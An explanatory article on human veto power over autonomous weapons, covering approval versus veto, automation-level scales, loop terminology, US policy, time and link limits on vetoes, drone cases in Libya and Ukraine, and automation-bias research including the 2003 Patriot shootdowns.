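# Human veto power over autonomous weapons

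## What is a human veto over a weapon?

A human veto over a weapon is a person's power to stop the weapon from doing what it would otherwise do on its own. The term comes up mostly in debates about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Armies and navies have used a limited kind of autonomous weapon for decades, chiefly guns and missile batteries that shoot down incoming missiles while a crew watches. Some newer weapons select targets with artificial intelligence (AI), and governments disagree about whether a person must always be able to stop them.

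An operator's part in an attack can differ even when the drone, its software and the target are the same. For example, an armed drone may be circling over a road when its camera software classifies a truck as a military fuel carrier. In one case, the drone sends the picture to an operator and keeps circling, attacking only if the operator presses a key. In a second case, it sends the picture with a notice that it will dive in fifteen seconds, and it dives unless the operator presses a key to stop it. In a third case, the drone has no radio link, so it dives on the truck without anyone being able to see the picture or stop the attack.

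### Approval, veto, abort and deactivation

A human veto over a weapon is the power to stop a strike that will otherwise go ahead. If the weapon instead requires approval, it does not strike until a person authorizes it. The operator and screen can be the same under either arrangement, and the results may look alike while the operator is quick, attentive and connected. The results differ when the operator sends nothing, perhaps because they are busy with another screen, undecided or wounded, or because the enemy has jammed the link. In all of these cases, a drone subject only to a veto still strikes its target, whereas one that needs approval does not.

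Suppose the software proposes 100 targets in an hour, 10 of them mistaken, and the operator has time to examine a random 60 and judges them all correctly. On average, the 60 will include 54 sound targets and 6 mistakes. Under an approval rule, the weapon strikes the 54 and hits nothing by mistake, but 36 sound targets escape because the operator never examined them. Under a veto, the operator stops 6 strikes and the other 94 go ahead, 4 of them mistaken. Letting 36 targets through is a disaster if they are missiles closing on a ship, but if the targets are vehicles in a town, the 4 mistaken strikes may matter far more than the 36 escapes.

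Vetoes are most common in missile defence, where attacks can come too fast for a person to approve each shot. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) reports that at least 30 countries had or were developing defensive systems for such attacks.

To abort an attack is to call it off after launch, or after the weapon has begun to engage. The power to abort is a veto over the last stage of an attack, and a person can approve a strike without having that power. A cruise missile may fly for several hours, so a good deal can change at the target after the last human decision. Controllers can send new instructions to some guided weapons in flight. The Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile, for example, has a communications link that lets them retarget it. Nobody can recall a "fire and forget" weapon. Scharre and Horowitz point out that this has been normal for projectiles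 since the sling and stone, and that the ability to call one back is recent.

Deactivation switches off the weapon or one of its functions, which prevents further attacks until someone turns it on again. The crew of a defensive system usually works beside it or inside the vehicle it protects, so the crew can disable the hardware by hand if the software stops responding to commands. Scharre and Horowitz concede, though, that an engagement may be over before the crew can prevent a wrong shot. In that case, the crew has no usable veto over that shot but can still prevent the next one.

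The veto that matters for a weapon is a veto over its critical functions, which are selecting a target and applying force to it. People can direct the rest of a mission without controlling these functions. For example, on 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, which draws on an investigation by The New York Times, operators directed the drone to the gas station and its software then picked the specific object to hit, apparently the propane tanks. To veto that choice, an operator would have had to learn of it, have time to judge it, and have a working way to turn the drone away before impact.

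### From undersea vehicles to weapons

Engineers were grading how work is divided between people and computers long before diplomats discussed autonomous weapons. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, and its scale of ten "levels of automation" became the standard reference. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reproduces the scale.

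At level 1 the person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 2 the computer helps by setting out the options, at level 3 it suggests one of them, and at level 4 it selects an action, which the person may or may not take. At level 5 the computer carries out the action it has selected if the person approves. At level 6 it selects an action and informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". From level 7 upwards the computer does the whole job, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what it reports to the person. It reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only what it selects for reporting at level 9. At level 10 the computer also determines whether to do the job.

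The line between approval and veto therefore falls between levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale, where an operator's silence begins to count as consent instead of refusal.

Noel Sharkey, chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons, adapted this line of research to weapons. A version of the resulting scale was in print by February 2014, in ICIP's *Losing control of our humanity* (2014). The later wording, from Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, has five levels:

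1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. The program lists targets, and a person chooses which of them to attack.
3. The program selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. The program selects a target, and a person has a restricted time to veto the attack.
5. The program selects a target and starts the attack with no human involvement.

Level 4 is the veto, which Sharkey judges unacceptable. It corresponds to level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale, except that the weapon's operator has a restricted time to stop the machine, while the undersea vehicle's operator had plenty. Sharkey also has a single level in place of their levels 7 to 10. That makes sense for weapons, since a report after the strike comes too late for the people it hit.

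The five levels describe how an attack begins, but not whether anyone can call it off once it is under way. Sharkey lists a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack as a separate condition, which applies even at level 1.

Scales of this sort have lost favour. Tsamados and colleagues note that no proper guidance exists on applying the 1978 levels in different settings, and that even the researchers who devised them came to rely on them less. Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist, objects that a single scale implies that more automation must mean less human control. Shneiderman treats the two as separate quantities and wants designers to aim for a high degree of both. A US military advisory board had already given up on levels in 2012.

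### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers more often describe the operator's place in terms of a "loop", the repeating cycle of decisions in which a machine does its task. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, defined the usual terms in April 2015 for diplomats meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States use this treaty to discuss what UN texts call lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. Under the definitions in CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), a machine with a human "in the loop" does something and then stops until a person takes a positive action. With a human "on the loop", the machine does not wait, but a person can intervene to stop it. With a human "out of the loop", the machine acts and nobody can intervene.

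A human in the loop must approve the weapon's action, while a human on the loop can veto it. The second arrangement is also called supervised autonomy. Wood (2026), a philosopher who defends some uses of weapons that nobody can override, uses "off the loop" for cases where no human has the power to intervene. Wood adds that a human is on the loop only if the power to override the machine is persistent. An operator whose radio link fails halfway through a flight is therefore on the loop for the first half and off it for the second.

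Terms such as "human in the loop" have no fixed legal status and are less official than they sound. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected an American general who believed that US policy required a human in the decision. The policy then in force did not contain the phrase "human in the loop".

The January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is designed to let operators step in and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

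A supervised weapon still counts as autonomous under this definition because it selects its own targets, even if the crew can stop it. The wording on damage also doesn't require a veto over every strike, so a weapon could meet it and still make a wrong attack or two before its operators stopped it.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, written in 2026 after the White House had ordered an update of the directive, roughly matches "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones. But the US category alone doesn't show whether a person can still prevent a strike. The Department of Defense counts many fire-and-forget homing missiles as semi-autonomous because an operator picked the target and procedures make it likely that the missile will find nothing else, even though nobody can stop such a missile after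 launch. A defensive gun that picks its own targets counts as autonomous, although its crew can stop it at any moment.

A weapon can also be hard to categorize. The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a model of tank. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation seen twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt them one by one, it is doubtful whether the brigade's original choice still applies to each tank.

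### Control and intelligence as separate dimensions

Neither the loop terms nor the US categories measure how sophisticated a machine is, a central point of Scharre's 2015 talk. Three dimensions of autonomy are the machine's relation to the person who controls it, its intelligence, and the task it performs. A toaster and a landmine are about equally simple, and nobody intervenes in what either does once someone has set it, but they perform different tasks. A very intelligent system can still have a human in or on the loop. Scharre told the delegates that an autonomous weapon "need not be very intelligent", and Wood likewise includes purely mechanical devices among autonomous weapons.

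Intelligence comes in degrees, and Scharre and Horowitz found no clear boundaries between machines that people call automatic, automated, autonomous and intelligent. Still, weapons can be roughly divided into simple and intelligent systems. A simple system reacts to a fixed, known trigger, such as pressure, a radar signal or an object's speed. An intelligent system has learned its behaviour from data or plans it during use, so its designers cannot list its outputs in advance. Either type may or may not have a human veto, which gives four kinds of weapon.

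| | Simple system | Intelligent system |
|---|---|---|
| A person has a veto | Goalkeeper, a Dutch defensive gun that fires at incoming projectiles | Altius, an American attack drone that recognises and tracks targets with AI |
| Nobody has a veto | Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for enemy radars and dives on them | V2U, a Russian attack drone that reportedly selects its targets with AI |

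Goalkeeper and Harpy both follow rules that people wrote beforehand. Goalkeeper's crew can see what the weapon is engaging and stop it, while the people who launch a Harpy do not know which radar it will find and cannot call it off. The Harpy dates from the early 1990s, so militaries had a weapon without a veto well before the current wave of AI.

The evidence for the right-hand column is thinner. Russia began using the V2U in February 2025, and the claim that it completes attacks without operator control comes from Russia's enemy, Ukrainian intelligence. Altius is in the table because its American maker, Anduril, has advertised it with an "operator on the loop", which is a veto. But Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that the operator must make the final call on each target, which is approval. The same drone could apparently work either way, depending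 on its settings and its users' rules. Its place in the table therefore depends partly on policy, which an army under pressure could change without buying a new drone.

The table also shows that the V2U both lacks a human veto and is an intelligent machine, which makes the two easy to confuse. Harpy lacks a veto too, but whoever launches one knows what kind of signal will trigger its attack. With a drone that uses learned target recognition, nobody can list everything the software will accept as a target.

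## When does an operator lose the ability to stop a weapon?

An operator can stop a weapon only if there is enough time to do it. The available time starts when the machine's choice becomes visible to the operator and ends at the last moment when an abort would still work. Within it, the operator has to notice the choice, assess it and decide, the command has to reach the weapon, and the weapon has to act on it. A veto therefore exists only if:

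*time available > time to notice + assess + decide + transmit + act*

Suppose a drone alerts its operator fifteen seconds before it dives on a truck, and ignores commands once it is diving. The operator takes five seconds to look up at the screen, studies the picture for seven and hesitates for two. The abort command takes a second to arrive, and the drone needs another second to cancel the dive. The total is sixteen seconds, so the drone hits the truck despite the operator's command. If the dive lasted ten seconds and the drone accepted an abort until five seconds before impact, the same operator would have twenty seconds and could stop the strike.

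Designers can lengthen or shorten the time an operator has to stop a weapon. Software may select a target well before it displays anything, which leaves the operator less time to intervene. The operator always loses the ability to stop the weapon before impact, because a diving drone cannot turn away in the final metres.

In missile defence, the incoming missile's speed largely determines how long an operator has to veto a shot. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, takes 50 seconds to reach a ship that detects it at 15 kilometres, but only 5 seconds if the ship detects it at 1.5 kilometres. The crew has less time than that for a veto, because their own weapon must fire before the missile arrives. If the ship detects the missile at 15 kilometres and must fire while it is still 6 kilometres away, the crew has 30 seconds to consider whether the object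 on the radar might be a friendly aircraft. If the missile were three times as fast, they would have 10 seconds.

The number of targets matters as much as their speed. Suppose software selects 40 targets within a minute and strikes them all unless the operator objects. An operator who needs ten seconds per target can review 6 of them, and the other 34 strikes go ahead unreviewed. Reviewing all 40 within the minute would take seven operators, each with a screen and a working link. One operator could instead halt everything with a single command, but that would stop the sound strikes along with the mistaken ones, and a crew under missile attack could hardly do without the sound ones.

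Even a perfect operator cannot veto an attack without enough time to do so. Some operators who did have time have still let a wrong attack go ahead.

### Automatic defences on ships and vehicles

Cook (2019), in *Taming Killer Robots*, names Israel's Iron Dome, the US Army's Patriot batteries and the US Navy's Phalanx gun as weapons with a human on the loop. Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, explains that such systems compare what their sensors detect with parameters people set beforehand.

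Whether a crew can use its veto in time depends largely on how far away the target is. Phalanx is a ship's last defence and fires at missiles that are only a mile or so away. Its crew then has a few seconds at most, and much less if the missile is supersonic, so it is unlikely to stop a mistaken burst.

Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers, fires missiles that reach much further, so its crew usually has more time. In its automatic modes, Aegis can launch at aircraft or missiles that meet criteria the crew has entered. The crew also has inhibit controls, which block launches until someone releases them. Long before an attack, the crew can consider whether to use an automatic mode at all, for instance if airliners cross the area. During an attack, the inhibit controls still hold back any missile that has not left the ship, but the crew again has only seconds to use them if it is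 to save a particular aircraft.

Protection systems on armoured vehicles act too quickly for the crew to veto a shot. They detect an incoming rocket and destroy it a short distance from the vehicle. A rocket fired from 100 metres at 200 metres per second arrives in half a second, and people need about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on. The remaining time is too short for anyone to recognise a false alarm and stop the shot. The crew can only decide when the system is on, and they might turn it off while their own infantry walk beside the vehicle.

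It is debatable whether such weapons count as supervised. Human Rights Watch, which Cook quotes, treats a weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. Under the US definition, a system designed to let operators step in counts as supervised even if they rarely could. The time condition supports Human Rights Watch's view, though the answer can change from one engagement to the next. The crew of a ship's gun may have a real veto over firing at a slow aircraft they have tracked for minutes, but none over firing at a missile that appears a mile away.

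### The Lohatlha accident

An accident in South Africa shows how little a crew can do once a gun is firing in the wrong direction. On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatlha, in the Northern Cape. The gun was not selecting targets at the time, although people sometimes cite the accident as an early case of a robot weapon firing on its own side. According to the defence minister in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), the crews had set all eight guns to manual and were firing at ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away. In manual mode, the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrel in position. In the alternative "electric" mode, the barrels move only within safety boundaries stored in a computer.

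The guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart. The gun at the right-hand end had a stoppage, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung all the way to the left and fired along the row.

Lekota told parliament that one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second, but other reports of the minister's account differ. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that the burst lasted an eighth of a second, while Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. These figures cannot all be right, because 15 shots in an eighth of a second would be 120 a second, far beyond any gun of this kind. In every version, the burst was over within two seconds, which is too short for a person to grasp what is happening, decide what to do and reach a control. The swing must have given some warning,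 but the minister did not tell parliament how long it took.

The first newspaper account, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), described an officer who tried to stop the gun while it fired hundreds of shells and emptied its magazines. The minister's figures contradict the number of shells, so the officer's attempt is uncertain too.

Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reported that the army's board of inquiry traced the accident to a broken mechanical connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun sideways. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns and recommended a redesign.

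ITWeb reported soon after the accident that the army was looking into a possible software glitch. The board and the police both ruled out a glitch and human negligence. The finding on negligence is disputed. Richard Young, who ran a South African defence technology company, told Engelbrecht that the gun's end-stops appeared to have been missing. End-stops keep a gun from turning beyond a set arc, and Young said they would also have cut its electrical and hydraulic systems. Outsiders have had little chance to check this. Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report* shows that a later defence minister confirmed the report was complete while an opposition party was still demanding its release.

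If Young is right, a simple mechanical block would have prevented deaths that no operator had time to prevent. Either way, Lohatlha suggests that a crew can be too slow to stop a weapon even when they are standing beside it and have no radio link that could fail. It is weak evidence about the dangers of autonomous targeting.

### How links fail

Sending the command is usually one of the quickest steps in a veto. But if the link fails, the command never arrives, and the operator cannot stop the weapon no matter how much warning they have.

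The operator needs the link to work in both directions, so that the weapon can send a picture or some other report and the operator can send a command back. If only the report is lost, the operator can still order an abort, but without knowing whether the attack is a mistake. If only the command channel is lost, the operator may see a mistaken attack but be unable to stop it.

In Ukraine, operators most often lose contact with a weapon because of jamming, in which the enemy drowns out the signal by transmitting on the same frequencies. Distance and terrain can also cut the signal when a low-flying drone drops behind a hill or below the horizon. Crews sometimes choose not to transmit because a radio signal can reveal where they are. The New York Times reporter Kramer (2026) notes in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that drone pilots have become prime targets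 in the war.

Some weapons have no channel for an abort command. The radar-hunting Harpy can search for up to two and a half hours beyond any operator's control, according to Cook. The lack of a channel can also help the attacker, because the enemy has no signal to jam.

An operator can keep a veto despite jamming if the drone is connected to them by a long optical fibre, which carries the video and commands without radio. Both sides in Ukraine use such drones. But according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the cable adds weight and reduces the drone's explosive payload and flight time. Software that finishes the attack by itself avoids these drawbacks but removes the operator's veto.

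### Finishing an attack that a person began

After losing its link, a drone may continue towards a target that a person has already chosen, or it may choose a target itself. Nobody can call off the attack in either case. A person who chose the target has at least judged it, but can no longer respond to a late change, such as a civilian car pulling up beside a military truck. If the drone chooses, nobody has judged the target at all.

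Many Ukrainian drones can finish an attack using a function called "target lock". El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* relays an explanation from Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment. The operator identifies the target on the video and marks it, and the guidance software then tracks it. If Russian jamming cuts the satellite navigation, the video or the command link on the final approach, the drone continues to the marked target. Zhluktenko calls the function quite useful because operators often lose the signal shortly before impact.

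An operator can lose the link to a drone even without jamming. The Hornet strike drone communicates with its operator through Starlink, the satellite internet service. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* reports that a steep dive or a sharp manoeuvre can make the antenna lose the satellites. The attack itself can therefore cut the link when the operator would need it to abort.

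Russia has a comparable function on the Molniya, a foam and plywood drone that initially cost about $300, according to CSIS, a Washington research institute. The operator locks on to a target, and if the signal fails, the drone completes the attack using its camera. CSIS says that every mass-produced version has basic AI functions of this kind and that Russia launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025.

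The Molniya's standard software follows an object that moves and stands out from its background, but it does not classify that object as a tank, a truck or anything else. The operator's judgment is therefore the only check on what the drone is about to hit. If the lock slipped from an army truck to a passing car after the drone lost its signal, the software could not detect the error.

When a drone loses contact with its operator, it can be unclear whether it is finishing an attack the operator chose or choosing a target itself. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones close to Russian air bases in trucks and attacked the aircraft there, in an operation it called Spiderweb. UNIAN relays Ukraine's account that when some of the drones lost their signal, they used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads armed automatically when they detected targets. People had chosen the bases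 and the kind of target, but the software apparently then selected which aircraft to hit. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes a similar arrangement, in which the operator guides a drone to an area and the drone searches there by itself once contact is lost. The expert warns that an error on a long flight could make the drone a threat to civilians or friendly forces.

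Video of an attack may not show whether a person or software was steering the weapon. The maker of the Lancet, a Russian drone, has said it hit fast-moving Ukrainian sea drones, which suggested that software was guiding the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like direct human control.

### Choosing a target without a link

The first widely reported claim that a drone had hunted people on its own concerned the 2020 fighting in Libya's civil war. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was investigating breaches of an arms embargo, found that Turkey had supplied one side with the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating forces and supply convoys, and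 that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

This establishes less than many headlines suggested. The panel described how people had programmed the weapons, but did not state that any particular attack took place without a link or attribute any death to a Kargu-2 acting alone. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces a Verge article that makes both points. The article also applies a remark about "significant casualties" to the retreating forces, whereas in the panel's text the remark refers to Pantsir air-defence systems.

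Two analysts interviewed for the article disagreed about how much to infer. Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel had heavily implied that the drone used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but said we don't know that it did. Long-range rockets and howitzers were also firing in the same battle, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon. The manufacturer, STM, later denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). The Libyan case therefore shows at most that a drone with this capability was probably present.

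A more specific claim comes from only one person, the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who told New Scientist in June 2026 about a test near Chasiv Yar, Ukraine, around mid-2024. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* reports that ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. The drones had no connection and sent no video. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

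Afterwards the unit sent human-piloted drones to inspect the area. Kokhanovskyy, who had supplied the technology but did not oversee the test, mentioned a couple of soldiers and a truck among the targets. Nobody had recorded the attack, so the unit inferred that its autonomous drones had killed the soldiers. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the account and prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. That description of the rule is hard to reconcile with the widespread use of target lock, unless the ban covers only the choice of target. The test may well have happened, but a second witness or video would make the account much stronger.

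Ukrainian specialists have taken apart Russian V2U attack drones that they recovered, and CSIS reports that the drones' communications equipment changed during 2025. Drones from June and July contained modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have had some contact with them. Those from October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication, so nobody could have stopped them after launch. They did contain a small Nvidia computer, and the V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available program for detecting objects in images.

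It is less certain what the earlier V2Us did by themselves. According to CSIS, in May 2025 seven of them left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. CSIS treats this as autonomous target selection, but an operator may have played some part, because the incident came before the first drones known to lack modems, and the ones recovered in the following two months still had modems. By May 2026, Russia was using AI-driven V2Us against gas stations in Kharkiv, according to an adviser to Ukraine's president quoted in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026).

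The best-documented deaths are those of the three civilians killed in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The drone was a Molniya with software that went well beyond the standard lock. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises why Ukrainian investigators considered it fully autonomous. The drones used in these attacks had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Each recovered drone had an Nvidia minicomputer. Its data was unencrypted, so experts could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course and code for the kinds of target it had been trained to recognise.

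The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody could stop the drone. But a drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either, so the investigators rely on the code as evidence that this one chose its own target. Their findings come from one side in the war, although The New York Times photographed the computers in two other drones and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza notes that the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the newspaper that these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

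Ukraine has been testing similar technology. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukrainian forces had tried a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea. The targets were fuel stores and military equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Meduza had found no reports of deaths from those attacks by late August 2026.

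The drone in Zaporizhzhia never reached the object it had selected. Tom's Hardware reports that it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. So the immediate cause of the deaths was a navigation failure, whatever target the software had picked. A pilot watching through the camera might have flown the drone over the building or turned it away. The city's defenders cannot jam a drone that receives no signals, so they have put up about 240 miles of netting and propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the image recognition.

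## Do people who can stop a weapon do so when they should?

An operator with enough time to stop a wrong attack must still recognise that it is wrong and be willing to stop it. Suppose a drone shows its operator a truck, labels it a military fuel carrier and waits a minute before diving. The minute may not help much if the operator has only the drone's picture and label. A call to troops near the road might reveal that the truck belongs to a dairy. The operator therefore needs some information that does not come from the weapon.

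The operator also needs to know how the machine fails. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people can intervene in an automated process only if they can tell whether intervening would be useful, where to intervene and what effect it would have. Herrmann writes about civilian AI, such as cars that park themselves, but the point also applies to weapons. An operator who knows that the software often mislabels trucks seen from behind can check those trucks more carefully and spend less time on the rest.

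An operator who sees that an attack is a mistake may still not stop it. Some must ask a superior first, which takes time. Others may expect to get into trouble if they stop an attack that turns out to have been sound. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. Under a veto, the weapon strikes unless the operator acts, so letting a mistaken strike happen probably feels safer than stopping it.

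### Automation bias and loss of vigilance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong guidance, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. An operator with a veto can make either error, by looking at a mistaken target and accepting it, or by never looking at it because nothing on the screen suggested a problem.

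Sharkey explains automation bias using the difference between fast, automatic reasoning and slow, deliberate reasoning. Automatic reasoning settles on one interpretation, ignores what might be missing and tends to believe what it is told. For example, a man firing a rifle looks like a fighter, but a glance around might show that he is shooting at a wolf that is after his goats. Sharkey concludes that a short time to veto makes the bias worse, because deliberate reasoning needs time and attention.

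More accurate software can also make its supervisors less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If software is wrong about one target in a thousand, an operator who always agrees with it is right about the other 999, and may go weeks without any sign that agreeing is a bad habit.

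Attention fades as well. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on the psychologist's more than 35 years of experience with the Patriot, an American air and missile defence system. Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay highly vigilant over a machine that almost never needs them. They lose track of the situation, notice problems late and take longer to regain control. They also get less practice, so their skills decline. Training does not fully solve this, because the emergencies in which a person must step in are the hardest to rehearse. Pilots train far more than most operators, but CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* found that even they are prone to automation bias, partly because of how their displays are designed.

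### Experiments on target decisions

Researchers were measuring automation bias in weapon control before modern AI. In the early 2000s, the US Navy was developing the retargetable Tomahawk cruise missile and expected to launch as many as 128 in one strike. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested whether a computer should recommend which missile to redirect to a newly discovered target. They trained 64 engineering students for about an hour and a half and gave each two problems on paper. One problem included symbols showing how well the computer rated each candidate missile, and the other gave only the underlying data. For half the students, the briefing included intelligence that the computer had not taken into account and that made its top choice wrong.

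The students decided faster with the recommendations but were no more accurate overall. They usually answered correctly when the computer was right and made significantly more mistakes when it was wrong, even though they had the information needed to correct it. Cummings and Guerlain therefore dropped the recommendations from their next prototype. The computer would still work out which missiles could reach the target, a tedious search with a definite answer, but the controller would choose among them unaided.

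Other researchers have compared approval ("management by consent") with veto ("management by exception"). In an MIT simulation, one person supervised four drones that had to destroy a set of targets within a time limit. Management by exception gave the best results on several measures. But in related MIT work, operators who managed by exception showed signs of automation bias. Operators with a veto don't have to confirm each correct choice, so they may miss a wrong one.

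In the largest survey experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked roughly 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change their answer.

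People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Some familiarity with AI may make an operator more deferential than none. However, changing an answer could correct a mistake or introduce one, so these percentages measure reliance on the AI and not automation bias alone.

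Kahn and colleagues ran the same test in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's shape against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. In the trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences such as age and skill in the practice rounds.

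This is the most encouraging result for human control. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain it, though they acknowledge they cannot prove this. The civilians had also identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing, so many of them had little reason to prefer their own judgment. More importantly for a veto, the experiment could not measure errors of omission, because every participant was prompted to reconsider and then had to answer, whereas an operator with a veto may do nothing.

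People deferred far more when they had no way of checking. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants said from memory which it had shown, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot told them it could be wrong, and it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

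In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their judgment in 58% of the cases in which the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72% before they heard the robot to 54% in those cases. In an online experiment with 423 people, participants reversed their judgment in 67% of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Making the robot more humanlike had only a small effect.

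Deferring was more reasonable than these figures suggest. The participants were unsure of their memories, nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right, and those in the online experiment rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task did not resemble real military procedures and that future studies should use people with relevant expertise. Still, an operator who sees only a brief image and a label from the weapon is in a similar position.

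Soldiers may be more sceptical of moral advice than of advice about identification. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical military decisions, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser understood morality, and none reported following it blindly. But people do not always notice what has influenced them, so these self-reports are weaker evidence than the reversals that Holbrook and colleagues counted.

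### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

American Patriot crews killed three allied airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in two incidents that show how these problems combine in war. Hawley explains that the Patriot's semi-automatic mode requires an operator to approve each shot, while its automatic mode fires unless the operator vetoes the shot. An operator can also abort the missile in flight.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and other objects that are easy to confuse. When the army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. They used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, when there was too little time for people to manage each engagement. According to Hawley, the apparent success made the army complacent. Over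 the following years, it used less experienced crews and shortened their training.

On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

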